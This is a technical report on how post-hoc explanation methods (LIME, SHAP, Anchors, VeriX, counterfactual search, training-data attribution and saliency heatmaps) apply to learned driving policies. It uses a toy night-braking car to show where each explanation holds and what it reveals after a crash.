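# Post-hoc explanations of learned driving policies: where they hold and what they show after a crash

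## Learned driving policies and the kinds of explanation given for them

A learned driving policy is a trained function, nearly always a neural network, that turns what a car senses into steering and speed. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, adjusting them until the output resembles good driving. Reading the weights alone reveals almost nothing about why the car braked, so researchers and carmakers have developed many ways to explain these policies, such as heatmaps over camera images, written reasons, simplified copies of the policy, and statements of what the car would have done in a slightly different scene. Most of these explanations come from a separate procedure run after training, and most cover one decision or a limited set of tested ones. An explanation's value depends on exactly what it claims and where that claim holds, which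 matters a good deal after a crash.

### Policies, states and a car that brakes badly at night

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) gives the standard definition of a policy, which comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Given a set S of states and a set A of actions, a policy π assigns to every state a probability distribution over the actions. If the policy always chooses the same action in the same state, it can be written as a = π(s). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several forms the action can take: a series of points for the car to pass through; a curve of speed and turning over the next few seconds; direct values for steering, throttle and brake; and a string of words.

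The state space is every situation the policy could face, whether or not anyone has recorded or tested it. A real car's state space is far too big to examine in full, so a toy example whose state space fits on a page is useful.

In a simple example, the state consists of a car's speed v (in m/s), its distance d (in m) from an obstacle ahead, and whether it is day or night. The car can only brake or carry on. By day it brakes when d is less than v²/10 + v, where v²/10 is the distance it needs to stop at a deceleration of 5 m/s², from v²/(2 × 5), and v is the distance it travels in one second. By night it has learned to brake only when d is less than 15, whatever its speed.

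| Speed | By day, brakes below | By night, brakes below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 15 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 15 m |

A network could plausibly end up like this if its night recordings all came from slow streets, where 15 m is more than enough to stop. Below about 8.2 m/s (30 km/h), the night rule is the more cautious of the two, so a tester who tried the car at night in a car park would be reassured. At 10 m/s, the car still stops in time if the brakes act immediately, because it needs 10 m and has 15 m. At 20 m/s, it needs 40 m but still has only 15 m, so it hits the obstacle at nearly 16 m/s.

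Visited states are the states a policy encounters while driving, weighted by how often each occurs. They are a small and unrepresentative part of the state space, and they depend partly on the policy, because braking now changes what the car faces a second later. In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) give this as one reason why you cannot predict from a good test-set score how a car will perform on the road.

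Engineers test driving policies in two ways. In open-loop testing, they feed the policy recorded states and compare its output with what the recorded driver did. In closed-loop testing, the policy's own actions determine the next state, usually in a simulator. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but is "completely indifferent to your actions". Waymo regards replay alone as insufficient.

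The toy car shows what replay misses. Suppose a human approaches an obstacle at night at 20 m/s, starts braking at 60 m and stops 40 m later, with 20 m to spare. When that log is replayed, the policy disagrees with the human for the four seconds of braking, since d never falls below 15. An engineer sees an error on some frames, but each new frame resets the car to the human's position and speed, so the log still ends with the car stopped safely. If the policy drives instead, the car reaches 15 m still doing 20 m/s, a state that appears nowhere in the recording. An explanation checked only against the log has not been tested in that state either.

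### What is on the roads

The older design is the modular stack, which has separate components for perception (what is around the car), prediction (where those objects will go next), planning and control. Each component passes its output to the next, and some may themselves be neural networks. Zablocki and colleagues note that the cars that won the American DARPA races of 2005 and 2007 worked this way. The outputs passed between components help investigators locate a fault. If perception reported an obstacle at 40 m and the planner did nothing, the fault is in the planner. The drawback is that an error in an early component carries through to later ones and grows.

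An end-to-end network replaces the chain with one model, trained as a whole to turn sensor input into steering or a planned trajectory. A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) outputs both text about the scene and a trajectory. Hu and colleagues write it as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (camera images, an instruction, the car's own speed), F is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, and H is the "head" that converts F's internal result into an action, a. In some designs, F and H produce the action directly. In others, F only sends guidance, in words or numbers, to a separate planner that produces the trajectory, so the written reason and the car's movement come from different components.

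Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the clearest example of an end-to-end driving system that customers use. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), version 12 replaced the whole path from cameras to controls with a single network in 2024, and version 14 was on the road in the United States, Canada and South Korea by March 2026. A human driver must supervise the system at all times.

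Waymo's driverless cars use a hybrid design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that is trained end to end but also outputs structured items, such as objects and road layout. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the model proposes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* drew the conclusion in its title from this description. Waymo still distinguishes its design from a pure end-to-end network, which it regards as a black box.

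According to Waymo, its large model is too big to run in the car, so the company trains a smaller model to copy it, and the smaller model does the driving. An explanation of the large model therefore does not by itself explain the model that drove. Even a perfect explanation of the smaller model would leave out the checking layer, which may have overridden its output.

*VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), an August trade-press article in 中国汽车报, reports that carmakers in China are launching some cars with end-to-end systems and others with VLAs. Supporters of VLAs there see it as an advantage that the decision comes with words an engineer or user can follow.

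Nvidia, which supplies carmakers with driving computers and software, is taking the same approach but adds a classical stack as a safeguard. Its Alpamayo 2 Super is a VLA with 34 billion parameters, which the company shrinks to about 2 billion for use in a car. The classical stack runs beside it, and an arbitration layer chooses between the two trajectories in real time, according to a sponsored conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026). The European robotaxis, vans and trucks that build on Nvidia's platform were still in development or testing in October 2026, according to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

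### Four distinctions

Writers on this subject use several pairs of terms that look interchangeable and aren't.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to the policy after training, whereas a built-in explanation is part of what the car executes. Zablocki and colleagues use "post-hoc" in this sense, but Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, use it for methods that run after the decision. This report uses Zablocki and colleagues' meaning because it suits driving better, since a tool added to a trained network may well show its heatmap before the car has turned.

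Explanations are local or global depending on how much of the state space they are meant to cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, or for decisions in nearby states. For example, the toy car braked at 50 m because it was doing 20 m/s by day, and at that speed it brakes below 60 m. The next section covers how far such an explanation extends before it becomes false (its validity region). A global explanation is meant to hold over the whole state space, but may not. Someone who fits a rule to daytime drives alone will get "brakes when d is less than v²/10 + v", a global claim that is wrong on a fast road at night.

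The surveys also differ in how they use "global" and "local". Kuznietsov and colleagues add a middle category, the cohort, for a group of cases such as all approaches in the dark. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) uses "global" for an account of the vehicle's entire behaviour and "local" for one of some subset of it, so readers have to check which sense each survey uses.

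An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the action, and plausible to the extent that it sounds right to the person hearing it. Suppose the toy car is doing 10 m/s at night and brakes at 14 m, and the screen shows the caption "Braking, because the safe distance at this speed is 20 m." The physics is correct, the caption fits the action, and a passenger would accept it. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the night rule does not use safe distance. The car would not have braked at 18 m, even though that is also less than the safe distance. Zablocki and colleagues argue that built-in explanations of a transparent system are faithful by design, whereas post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be, and a developer may even have tuned them to persuade. Kuznietsov and colleagues use "justifiability" to mean showing that an output was good without showing how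 the system computed it. A fair number of the explanations given in driving are justifications in this sense.

The last distinction is between surrogates and structural models. A surrogate is a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the policy and read in its place. A structural model is a policy whose own executed parts (rules, costs, named concepts) are the explanation. A decision tree, which is a branching list of yes-or-no questions, is a surrogate if it imitates a network that drives the car, and structural if it drives the car itself. The same tree could fill either role, but a surrogate can be wrong about the car's policy, while a structural tree can only drive badly because it is the policy.

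Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that it is hard to quantify how well a surrogate model represents the original policy. The usual measure, fidelity, is the share of test states in which the two choose the same action. There were few surrogates to measure for end-to-end driving in 2024, when Atakishiyev and colleagues found no studies to list that translated a whole network into a more readable model.

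A "global" explanation, which describes the whole policy, need not be "built-in", though readers often confuse the two. The simplest example is a surrogate, which describes the whole policy but is post-hoc. *xSRL*, a paper by Shefin, Rahman and colleagues on reinforcement learning in general rather than cars, discusses reward decomposition, which is built-in but not global. It splits an agent's estimate of future reward into components, so that a reader can see which of them favoured an action. The split is part of the agent's own decision model, but it explains only one time step. The paper also discusses a graph that summarises a finished agent. The procedure takes up to 500 time steps of the agent's behaviour, groups similar states into nodes and draws the actions as arrows with their probabilities. The graph is meant to show the whole strategy, but it is post-hoc and based on a sample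 of visited states.

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Heatmap for one camera frame | Surrogate tree; summary graph |
| Built-in | Reward decomposition at one step | The rules the car itself runs |

### Who asks, and the case of Molly

Omeiza and colleagues sort the people who want explanations into three groups: end-users (passengers, pedestrians and other road users); developers and technicians; and regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. They also sort the questions into "why did you do X?", "why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?" A "what if" question calls for a counterfactual, a statement of what the policy would have done if the state had differed in a specified way.

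Passengers mostly want to know that the car is in control. The user studies that Zablocki and colleagues review found that an explanation builds more trust before a manoeuvre than after it, and that too much detail can make people anxious. A short, plausible sentence is enough to reassure passengers, which is a reason not to reuse it as evidence later. Engineers need to know where the policy fails, including in states nobody has complained about yet. For the toy car, they would want the whole night column of the table above.

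Investigators start from one event, often with very little information. The standard illustration is the Molly problem, which the Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised as a counterweight to trolley problems, the dilemmas about whom a car should hit. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes the scenario. A young girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her. There are no eyewitnesses. The question is what should happen next and what the car should have recorded. The scenario leaves out how the collision happened so that people have to think about the many ways it could have.

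In the survey that went with the scenario, the great majority thought automated cars would stop at the scene, call the police and record the accident, and most thought they should. The respondents apparently did not know that cars at the time lacked some of these abilities and that the law might not require them. They were also less willing to pay for such features than to prefer cars that had them. The ITU report takes this as a hint that the market alone would not supply them.

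If the toy car was driving in Molly's street at night at 20 m/s, the investigator needs to know what distance it registered, when it braked, and whether it would have braked sooner by day. The investigator can answer the first two questions from log data. The third is a counterfactual, and the investigator can answer it only by querying the version of the policy that was driving that night.

Zablocki and colleagues distinguish a detailed account of a single malfunction from the broader disclosure that a lawsuit could demand, such as source code, training and validation data, or a full analysis of performance. In Molly's case, the detailed account would establish that the car braked at 15 m when it needed 40 m. The broader disclosure might reveal that the training set contained no fast night driving. Who should have noticed that gap would then be a question for negligence and product liability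 law more than for the study of networks.

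## What a local explanation claims, and for which states

In daylight, the toy car brakes when it is travelling at 10 m/s and an obstacle is 18 m ahead. We could truthfully explain this by saying that it was going too fast for that distance, that it would not have braked at night, or that it would not have braked at 9 m/s. Each explanation suggests something about other states, and a passenger or investigator will probably apply it to them. An explanation's validity region is the set of states in which what it implies about the policy is true. Two explanations can be equally right about the braking at 18 m and have very different validity regions.

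### A line fitted around one state

LIME, one of the best-known local methods, fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input. To explain an input x, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make altered copies z of it, run the network f on each copy, and choose the simple model g that minimises

L + Ω(g), where L = Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

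L is the squared error of g, summed over all the copies. The weight w(z) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The simple model g takes z′, a simplified description of the copy, as input. For a picture, z′ lists which patches remain and which ones LIME has greyed out. The result is usually a short list of features with weights.

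By day, the toy car's policy brakes whenever the margin m = v²/10 + v − d is above zero. At v = 10 and d = 18, the margin is 2. Near this state, it rises by about 3 for each extra m/s (the slope is v/5 + 1) and falls by 1 for each extra metre, so the linear approximation is m ≈ 2 + 3(v − 10) − (d − 18). A LIME-style fit to the daytime margin approaches this approximation as σ shrinks.

| State | Linear margin | Linear account predicts | Policy |
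|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 18 m, day | 2 | Brake | Brakes |
| 20 m/s, 55 m, day | −5 | Carry on | Brakes |
| 20 m/s, 30 m, night | 20 | Brake | Carries on |

The daytime error arises because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The true margin therefore exceeds the linear one by (v − 10)²/10, which is 0.4 m at 12 m/s but 10 m at 20 m/s. If an error of 0.4 m is acceptable, the linear account can be used by day between 8 and 12 m/s, at any distance. The night error comes from darkness, not from speed or distance. Even at 10 m/s and 18 m, the account fails as soon as it gets dark, because the policy then brakes only below 15 m.

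LIME's output contains the slopes but neither of these limits. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be so non-linear around an input that no linear explanation is faithful, and they suggest reporting how well g fits the altered copies. This check is useful, but it covers only the kinds of copies the analyst thought to make. If none of them is dark, the fit will look excellent even if g is wrong for dark scenes.

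*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search for the validity region directly. The method takes an existing explanation and looks for the largest box, centred on the explained input, in which the explanation meets a required accuracy everywhere. It samples inputs from a box, then tries a bigger box if they all meet that accuracy and a smaller one if any fails. For the toy car by day, the largest box in which the linear account always gets the action right extends just under 0.5 m/s and 0.5 m either side of the original state. The policy brakes everywhere in that box, so the slopes add nothing there to the prediction that the car brakes.

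The certificate holds only with high probability because the procedure can query only a limited number of inputs. If the explanation fails at one in 10,000 states inside the box, 1,000 uniformly random queries have about a 90% chance of missing every such state. Dhurandhar and colleagues raise the chance of finding one by concentrating queries around the points where the explanation has fit worst so far.

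### Dividing the credit between features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the network's output as the payoff, and call the result SHAP. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S) ]

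Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and val(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Feature i's share is the change in expected output when i is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. The shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the output expected when no features are known.

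That sum is exact for the explained state, and the method promises nothing about any other, so the validity region is a single state. Even there, the answer depends on what stands in for the unknown features. Suppose an analyst scores braking as 1 and carrying on as 0, and fills in unknown features from one reference state. The same braking at 10 m/s and 18 m by day then has three different explanations:

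| Reference state | Speed | Distance | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 40 m, day | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 m/s, 18 m, night | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 m/s, 40 m, night | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the last reference state, the car brakes only once all three features have their real values, so they share the credit equally. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one division of credit satisfies three reasonable conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only after someone has fixed val, and that this choice affects the result. The proof therefore doesn't show that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, although people sometimes read it that way.

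Analysts normally average over many reference states, but the problem remains. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can mean running the network on combinations that never occur. The alternative accounts for correlations between features, but it can credit a feature the policy ignores. If the toy car also detected whether the street lamps were lit but ignored that information, the lamps could still receive some credit because they come on at night.

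Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, adapt the method to policies by filling in the unknown features from the states the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. So two identical cars, one driven mostly by day and the other mostly at night, can get different explanations for the same braking.

Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car at a junction, where a sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. One version of the car follows only the direction. The other turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". Both turn right when they can read the whole sign, but in the first version direction has a share of 0.5 and distance has none, while in the second each has 0.25. Beechey and colleagues also distinguish behaviour from outcome. A left turn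 would have led to the destination by an equally long route, so the sign explains the turn but not the length of the journey. Similarly, an attribution for late braking does not by itself explain a collision.

### Rules that state where they apply

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) address LIME's "unclear coverage", the lack of stated limits on where its explanations apply. They instead explain an output with an anchor, an if-then rule meant to be enough on its own to fix that output. A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying it that get the same output as the original. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it. The algorithm looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is very likely to be at least 0.95.

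In a test of whether people could use the rules, 26 students saw explanations of a model's outputs and then predicted what it would do on new inputs, with "I don't know" as an option. In a task involving questions about a picture, students without explanations made a prediction 40% of the time, and 62% of those predictions were right. With a LIME explanation they made a prediction 72% of the time, and 58% were right, so the explanation made them more willing to predict but no more accurate. With an anchor they made a prediction 32% of the time, and 93% were right. On an income task, two LIME explanations did slightly better than two anchors, but the students usually recognised when a rule did not apply.

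A good anchor for the toy car is "by day, at 10 m/s or more, with less than 20 m to go, it brakes". This rule has no exceptions and states its own validity region. But the search might not find it, because dropping "by day" gives a rule that covers more states and is wrong only at night between 15 and 20 m. If 4% of the altered states that satisfy the shorter rule's conditions are at night, its precision is at least 96%. That passes the 95% threshold, so the search would select the shorter rule for its wider coverage. A night-time crash at 18 m would then fall inside the rule's stated region and contradict it. The 95% is measured over the altered states the analyst generated, so an investigator needs to know the mix of those states as well as the rule.

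### Proofs that the action cannot change

An abductive explanation is a set of features that provably guarantees the output, rather than "nearly always" producing it, as long as those features keep their values. The other features can take any values, and no feature can be dropped from the set without losing the guarantee. For the toy car's braking, the set is speed, distance and light, which is the whole state. This explanation is correct but not very informative, which tends to happen when the features outside the set are allowed to take any value.

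Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, therefore limit how far the other features may move. Their condition is that if every feature outside the explanation changes by no more than ε, the output changes by no more than δ (zero for a choice between actions). The limit has a large effect on the answer. If speed (in m/s) and distance (in m) may each move by ε, and the light may switch freely, the toy car's explanation grows as follows:

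| ε | Features that must stay fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Light |
| 1 | Light, speed |
| 2 | Light, speed, distance |

All three rows are provably true of the same braking. If a report gave the middle row without its ε, readers could wrongly conclude that distance did not matter.

VeriX finds such a set by going through the features one at a time. For each one, it uses a solver (a program that proves or refutes statements about the network) to check whether changing this feature, together with all those already released, could alter the output. If the solver proves it could not, VeriX releases the feature. If the solver finds a counterexample, which shows one way the output could change, the feature joins the explanation. The feature also joins if the solver reaches no answer, so the explanation may be larger than necessary but is never false.

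Wu and colleagues ran VeriX on a small traffic-sign network with ε at 0.5% of the brightness range. Explanations averaged 357 pixels and took about 14 minutes each, compared with 26 seconds for Anchors. They also tested 100 traffic-sign anchors by replacing the rest of the picture with other images, 1,000 times per anchor. Only 15 anchors kept their classification every time. In one case the network's classification changed from "keep right" to "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The comparison disadvantages Anchors because VeriX's guarantee covers only tiny changes in brightness, whereas the anchors were tested against completely different backgrounds. A rule with 95% precision will also usually fail at least once in 1,000 tries.

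For driving, the small ε is the bigger limitation. Nightfall, rain or a different street changes pixels by far more than 0.5%, so the proof doesn't cover the differences an investigator would ask about. Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX, with ε at 5%, to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, but its input was a greyscale image of only 27 by 54 pixels.

### The nearest state with a different action

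A minimal counterfactual is the smallest change to the state that changes the action. It claims only that the policy acts differently in the changed state and in no state closer to the original. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning, although "what would have made it brake?" is a natural question after a crash.

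*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes exact minimal counterfactuals and the exact region in which the action stays the same. The method requires a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state, and states made up of separate factors with discrete values. The user lists the factors and marks each as numerical or categorical. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus 1 for each categorical factor that differs. States at distance 1 are neighbours. The robustness region contains every state reachable from the original by moving between neighbours without the action changing.

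STACHE maps this region with a breadth-first search. It queries the policy in the original state, then in that state's neighbours, then in their neighbours. It continues only through states where the policy chooses the original action, and it records the states where the action differs. The first state it records is certain to be the nearest counterfactual, because it has already checked every nearer state. The method uses no surrogate model or sampling and needs no access to the network's weights.

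With whole-number speeds and distances, the toy car's braking at 10 m/s and 18 m by day has two counterfactuals at distance 1: slowing to 9 m/s and switching to night. If speed is measured in km/h instead, it must fall from 36 to 33, which is three steps, so switching to night becomes the only nearest counterfactual, even though the car is the same.

The toy car's robustness region also includes states where the policy brakes for different reasons, because the guarantee covers only the action. By day, the obstacle can come closer until it is 14 m away, and the car brakes throughout. If the light then switches to night, the car still brakes, but now because of the fixed 15 m rule.

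Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on two small standard environments. Taxi has 500 states, in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. When a fully trained policy picked up the passenger, the robustness region contained 3 states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the cab or the passenger immediately changed the action. When the same policy was driving south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 states. In MiniGrid, an agent walks to a goal in an empty room. The region for "move forward" contained 16 states at one position but only 2 at another, where moving the agent one cell made it turn instead.

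They interpret the region of 3 states as justified precision and the region of 2 as brittleness. That seems right, but the sizes alone are not enough to establish it. An untrained Taxi policy that drove into a wall had a region of 9 states, three times as large as the trained policy's region for a correct pickup. To interpret a region's size, the reader has to know what the car should do in the neighbouring states.

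### Factors, and what happens with a camera

STACHE is exact only when the state space is small enough to search. With speeds up to 40 m/s, distances up to 200 m, and day or night, the toy car has about 16,500 states, which a computer can search easily. Ten more factors with ten values each would multiply that number by ten billion. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shortened search that stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals, but it leaves the rest of the region unmapped.

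The choice of factors matters at least as much. If the user leaves "light" off the list, the search never covers night driving, and its exact answer applies only to daytime. A carmaker, a regulator and an injured person's expert could each choose different factors or units and get different exact answers. Anyone using the result as evidence would want the list of factors settled before the search, preferably not by one side alone.

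An end-to-end driving network has no such list of factors, because its input is camera images. Treating every pixel as a factor would satisfy the definitions, but one step would then make a single pixel very slightly brighter. The search would go through an enormous number of pictures that look identical to a person before reaching one in which it was dark. Elashkin and Grumberg accept that factors without meaning, such as raw pixels, give less interpretable counterfactuals.

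An investigator can instead vary meaningful factors, such as the time of day, and use a simulator or image editor to generate pictures of the same street at night. The search can still be exact, but only over the pictures that tool produces. If they differ from what the car's cameras record on a real night, the guarantee is of little use for judging how the policy behaves on the road. In a modular car, an investigator could vary the objects and distances passed to the planner, which would isolate the planner's behavior but leave perception untested.

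Another option is to look for named concepts inside the network. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, locate directions in a vision network's internal values that correspond to words such as "harbour" or "forest". They then find minimal sets of concepts that preserve the output when they erase all the others. Checking every combination of concepts takes exponentially many runs, so they assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer, which reduces each check to a single run. Their evidence supports this assumption for image classifiers, but it would need to be tested again for a driving policy, where adding "pedestrian" to a scene should often change the answer. Erasing one concept can also disturb others in practice, so the guarantee depends on how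 well the erasing isolates each concept.

### Explaining a decision by past mistakes

All the methods so far vary the state for a fixed policy, whereas *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) varies the training and holds the state fixed. It explains a decision by finding the smallest group of logged bad experiences whose removal from training changes that decision. A bad experience is a training step in which the vehicle collided, left the road, failed to yield, touched the lane edge or did something similar.

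The policy is a table rather than a neural network. For each state, it stores a value for each of nine combinations of steering and pedals, and the car picks the combination with the highest value. A state consists of seven coarse features, such as speed, position in the lane and the gap to an object. Because the log records every update to the table, Irfan and colleagues can replay training exactly, with chosen updates left out ("skip") or kept without their penalties ("neutralise").

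They first did this to all the bad experiences in each stage of training, then tested the resulting policies in CARLA, a driving simulator. On the full task, a 232 m loop with junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, the original policy reached the goal from 33 of 40 test starts. After either skipping or neutralising the final stage's bad experiences, the policy reached it from none. However, such an effect appeared in only three of the six training stages. Bad experiences made up about a fifth of the updates in the final stage, and there was no comparison with removing the same number of ordinary updates, so part of the collapse may be due simply to editing so much of the log.

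The explanations of single decisions are more precise. Irfan and colleagues took 47 decisions made shortly before one of the edited policies failed, in states where the original policy would have acted differently. For each decision, they found a small group of bad experiences whose removal changed the original policy's choice, and in 46 cases the new choice matched the failing policy's action. The median group contained one experience. In one example, the original policy steered left and braked because, in training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead from that state had taken the car off the road. Without the single update from that experience, accelerating straight ahead becomes the preferred action.

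Removing the same number of bad experiences at random never changed a choice. Removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so the bad experiences were not always the only cause. In a further test, the original policy took over from a failing one at the explained decision and reached the goal in 3 of 9 runs, but in none of the 9 without the explaining experiences.

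The validity region here is one state in one table, given one training log. The choices were often close (on the full task, the median gap between the best two actions was 0.009), which may partly explain why one experience was so often enough. The replay also leaves out how the car would have explored differently if the mistake had never happened. It is exact only for a table. In a neural network, one update shifts weights that affect many states, and Irfan and colleagues expect that tracing its influence would require approximations that need their own checks.

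D'BEAST also searches only among events that happened. If the toy car learned its night rule because its recordings lacked fast night driving, there is no log entry to remove.

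## Heatmaps and edited images for driving networks

A camera frame has too many pixels to treat each one as a separate factor, so explanations of camera-driven policies are usually pictures. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the frame by how much each part supposedly mattered to the steering or braking. To produce an edited image, an explanation method changes something in the scene, such as the colour of a traffic light, until the network's decision changes.

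### Heatmaps from gradients

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write as ∂S/∂x. It measures how much the network's output S (its score for braking, say) would change if pixel x became slightly brighter. The gradient can be badly misleading when the score has reached its maximum. Suppose the braking score depends only on the brightness x of a brake light ahead, with S = min(1, 2x). At x = 0.8 the score is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and the heatmap leaves the brake light dark, even though the light is the only reason the car is braking.

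Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the real one:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the brake-light example, the slope is 2 for the first 62.5% of the path and zero afterwards. The light therefore gets 0.8 × 2 × 0.625 = 1, which is the whole score. As with Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a completely black pixel always gets zero because x − x̄ is zero, even if the pixel shows the black clothes of a pedestrian in the road.

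Grad-CAM uses larger units than pixels. A convolutional network scans small filters across the image, and each layer produces feature maps, which are grids showing where each filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and computes Σ wₖAₖ, where wₖ is the average gradient of the output with respect to map k. The resulting heatmap is blurry but specific to one output, so "brake" and "steer left" can have different ones.

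### Nvidia's heatmaps for PilotNet

In 2016 Nvidia's engineers wanted a heatmap they could compute in a moving car. Their network, PilotNet, steered from a single front camera and had learned from images paired with a human driver's steering. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, used the strength of the network's responses instead of gradients. Their method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, and multiplies the two point by point. It repeats this back to the input image, so a region stays bright only if every layer responded there. The value for pixel X is

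φ(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π a

where γ(X) is the pixel's own value, c is a constant, P runs over the paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the product multiplies the responses a along each path. This takes less computation than running the network once.

VisualBackProp computes its heatmap from PilotNet's five convolutional layers and does not use the three later layers that turn their output into a steering command. Scrambling those three layers would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the heatmap unchanged. The method assumes that the fifth layer has already discarded most of what is irrelevant to steering.

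That assumption held up fairly well in a test by Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*. The heatmaps highlighted lane markings, the bases of other cars and, on unmarked roads, parked cars or the grass verge. One highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the engineers knew of none in the training data. In a test on 200 images, shifting only the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background changed it much less.

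This test was an intervention on the network, which many later heatmap studies lack. But the engineers first widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, an amount they chose by trial and error, so some of the surroundings moved too. They also moved all the regions together, so the test supports the claim that the highlighted areas jointly control most of the steering, but it doesn't establish that the construction vehicle had any effect.

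### Attention maps and masking

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the heatmap into the network. Their network divides each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and gives cell i an attention weight

αᵢ = exp(f(xᵢ, h)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ, h))

Here xᵢ is the network's description of the cell, h is its memory of earlier frames, and f is a scoring function it learns in training. The weights add up to 1, and the network multiplies each cell's description by its weight before computing the steering. Attention did not reduce accuracy much. On one of three datasets, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees without it.

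Kim and Canny tested how reliable these weights are as a built-in explanation. They grouped the high-attention areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and re-ran the network. On the two datasets for which they report the result, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no real effect on the steering. Their explanation is that attention has to cover any place where something important might be. For example, it covers bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers then detect that there is no sign.

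The attention weights describe a real step in the computation, but most of the highlighted areas did not influence the result. The filter can also discard areas that the network uses. If a network can steer by either the left or the right lane line, blacking out one leaves the other to steer by, so both appear irrelevant.

Attention maps are still in use. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, name TransFuser, InterFuser and ReasonNet as driving models that display attention weights to show which inputs were most influential. Kim and Canny's numbers are a good reason to ask for a masking test before accepting that the weights show this.

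### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues devised two simple tests to catch heatmaps that have little to do with the network. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. A heatmap that barely changes in these tests cannot explain what the network learned.

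Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative credit was lost almost at once, which a person looking at the picture would probably not notice.

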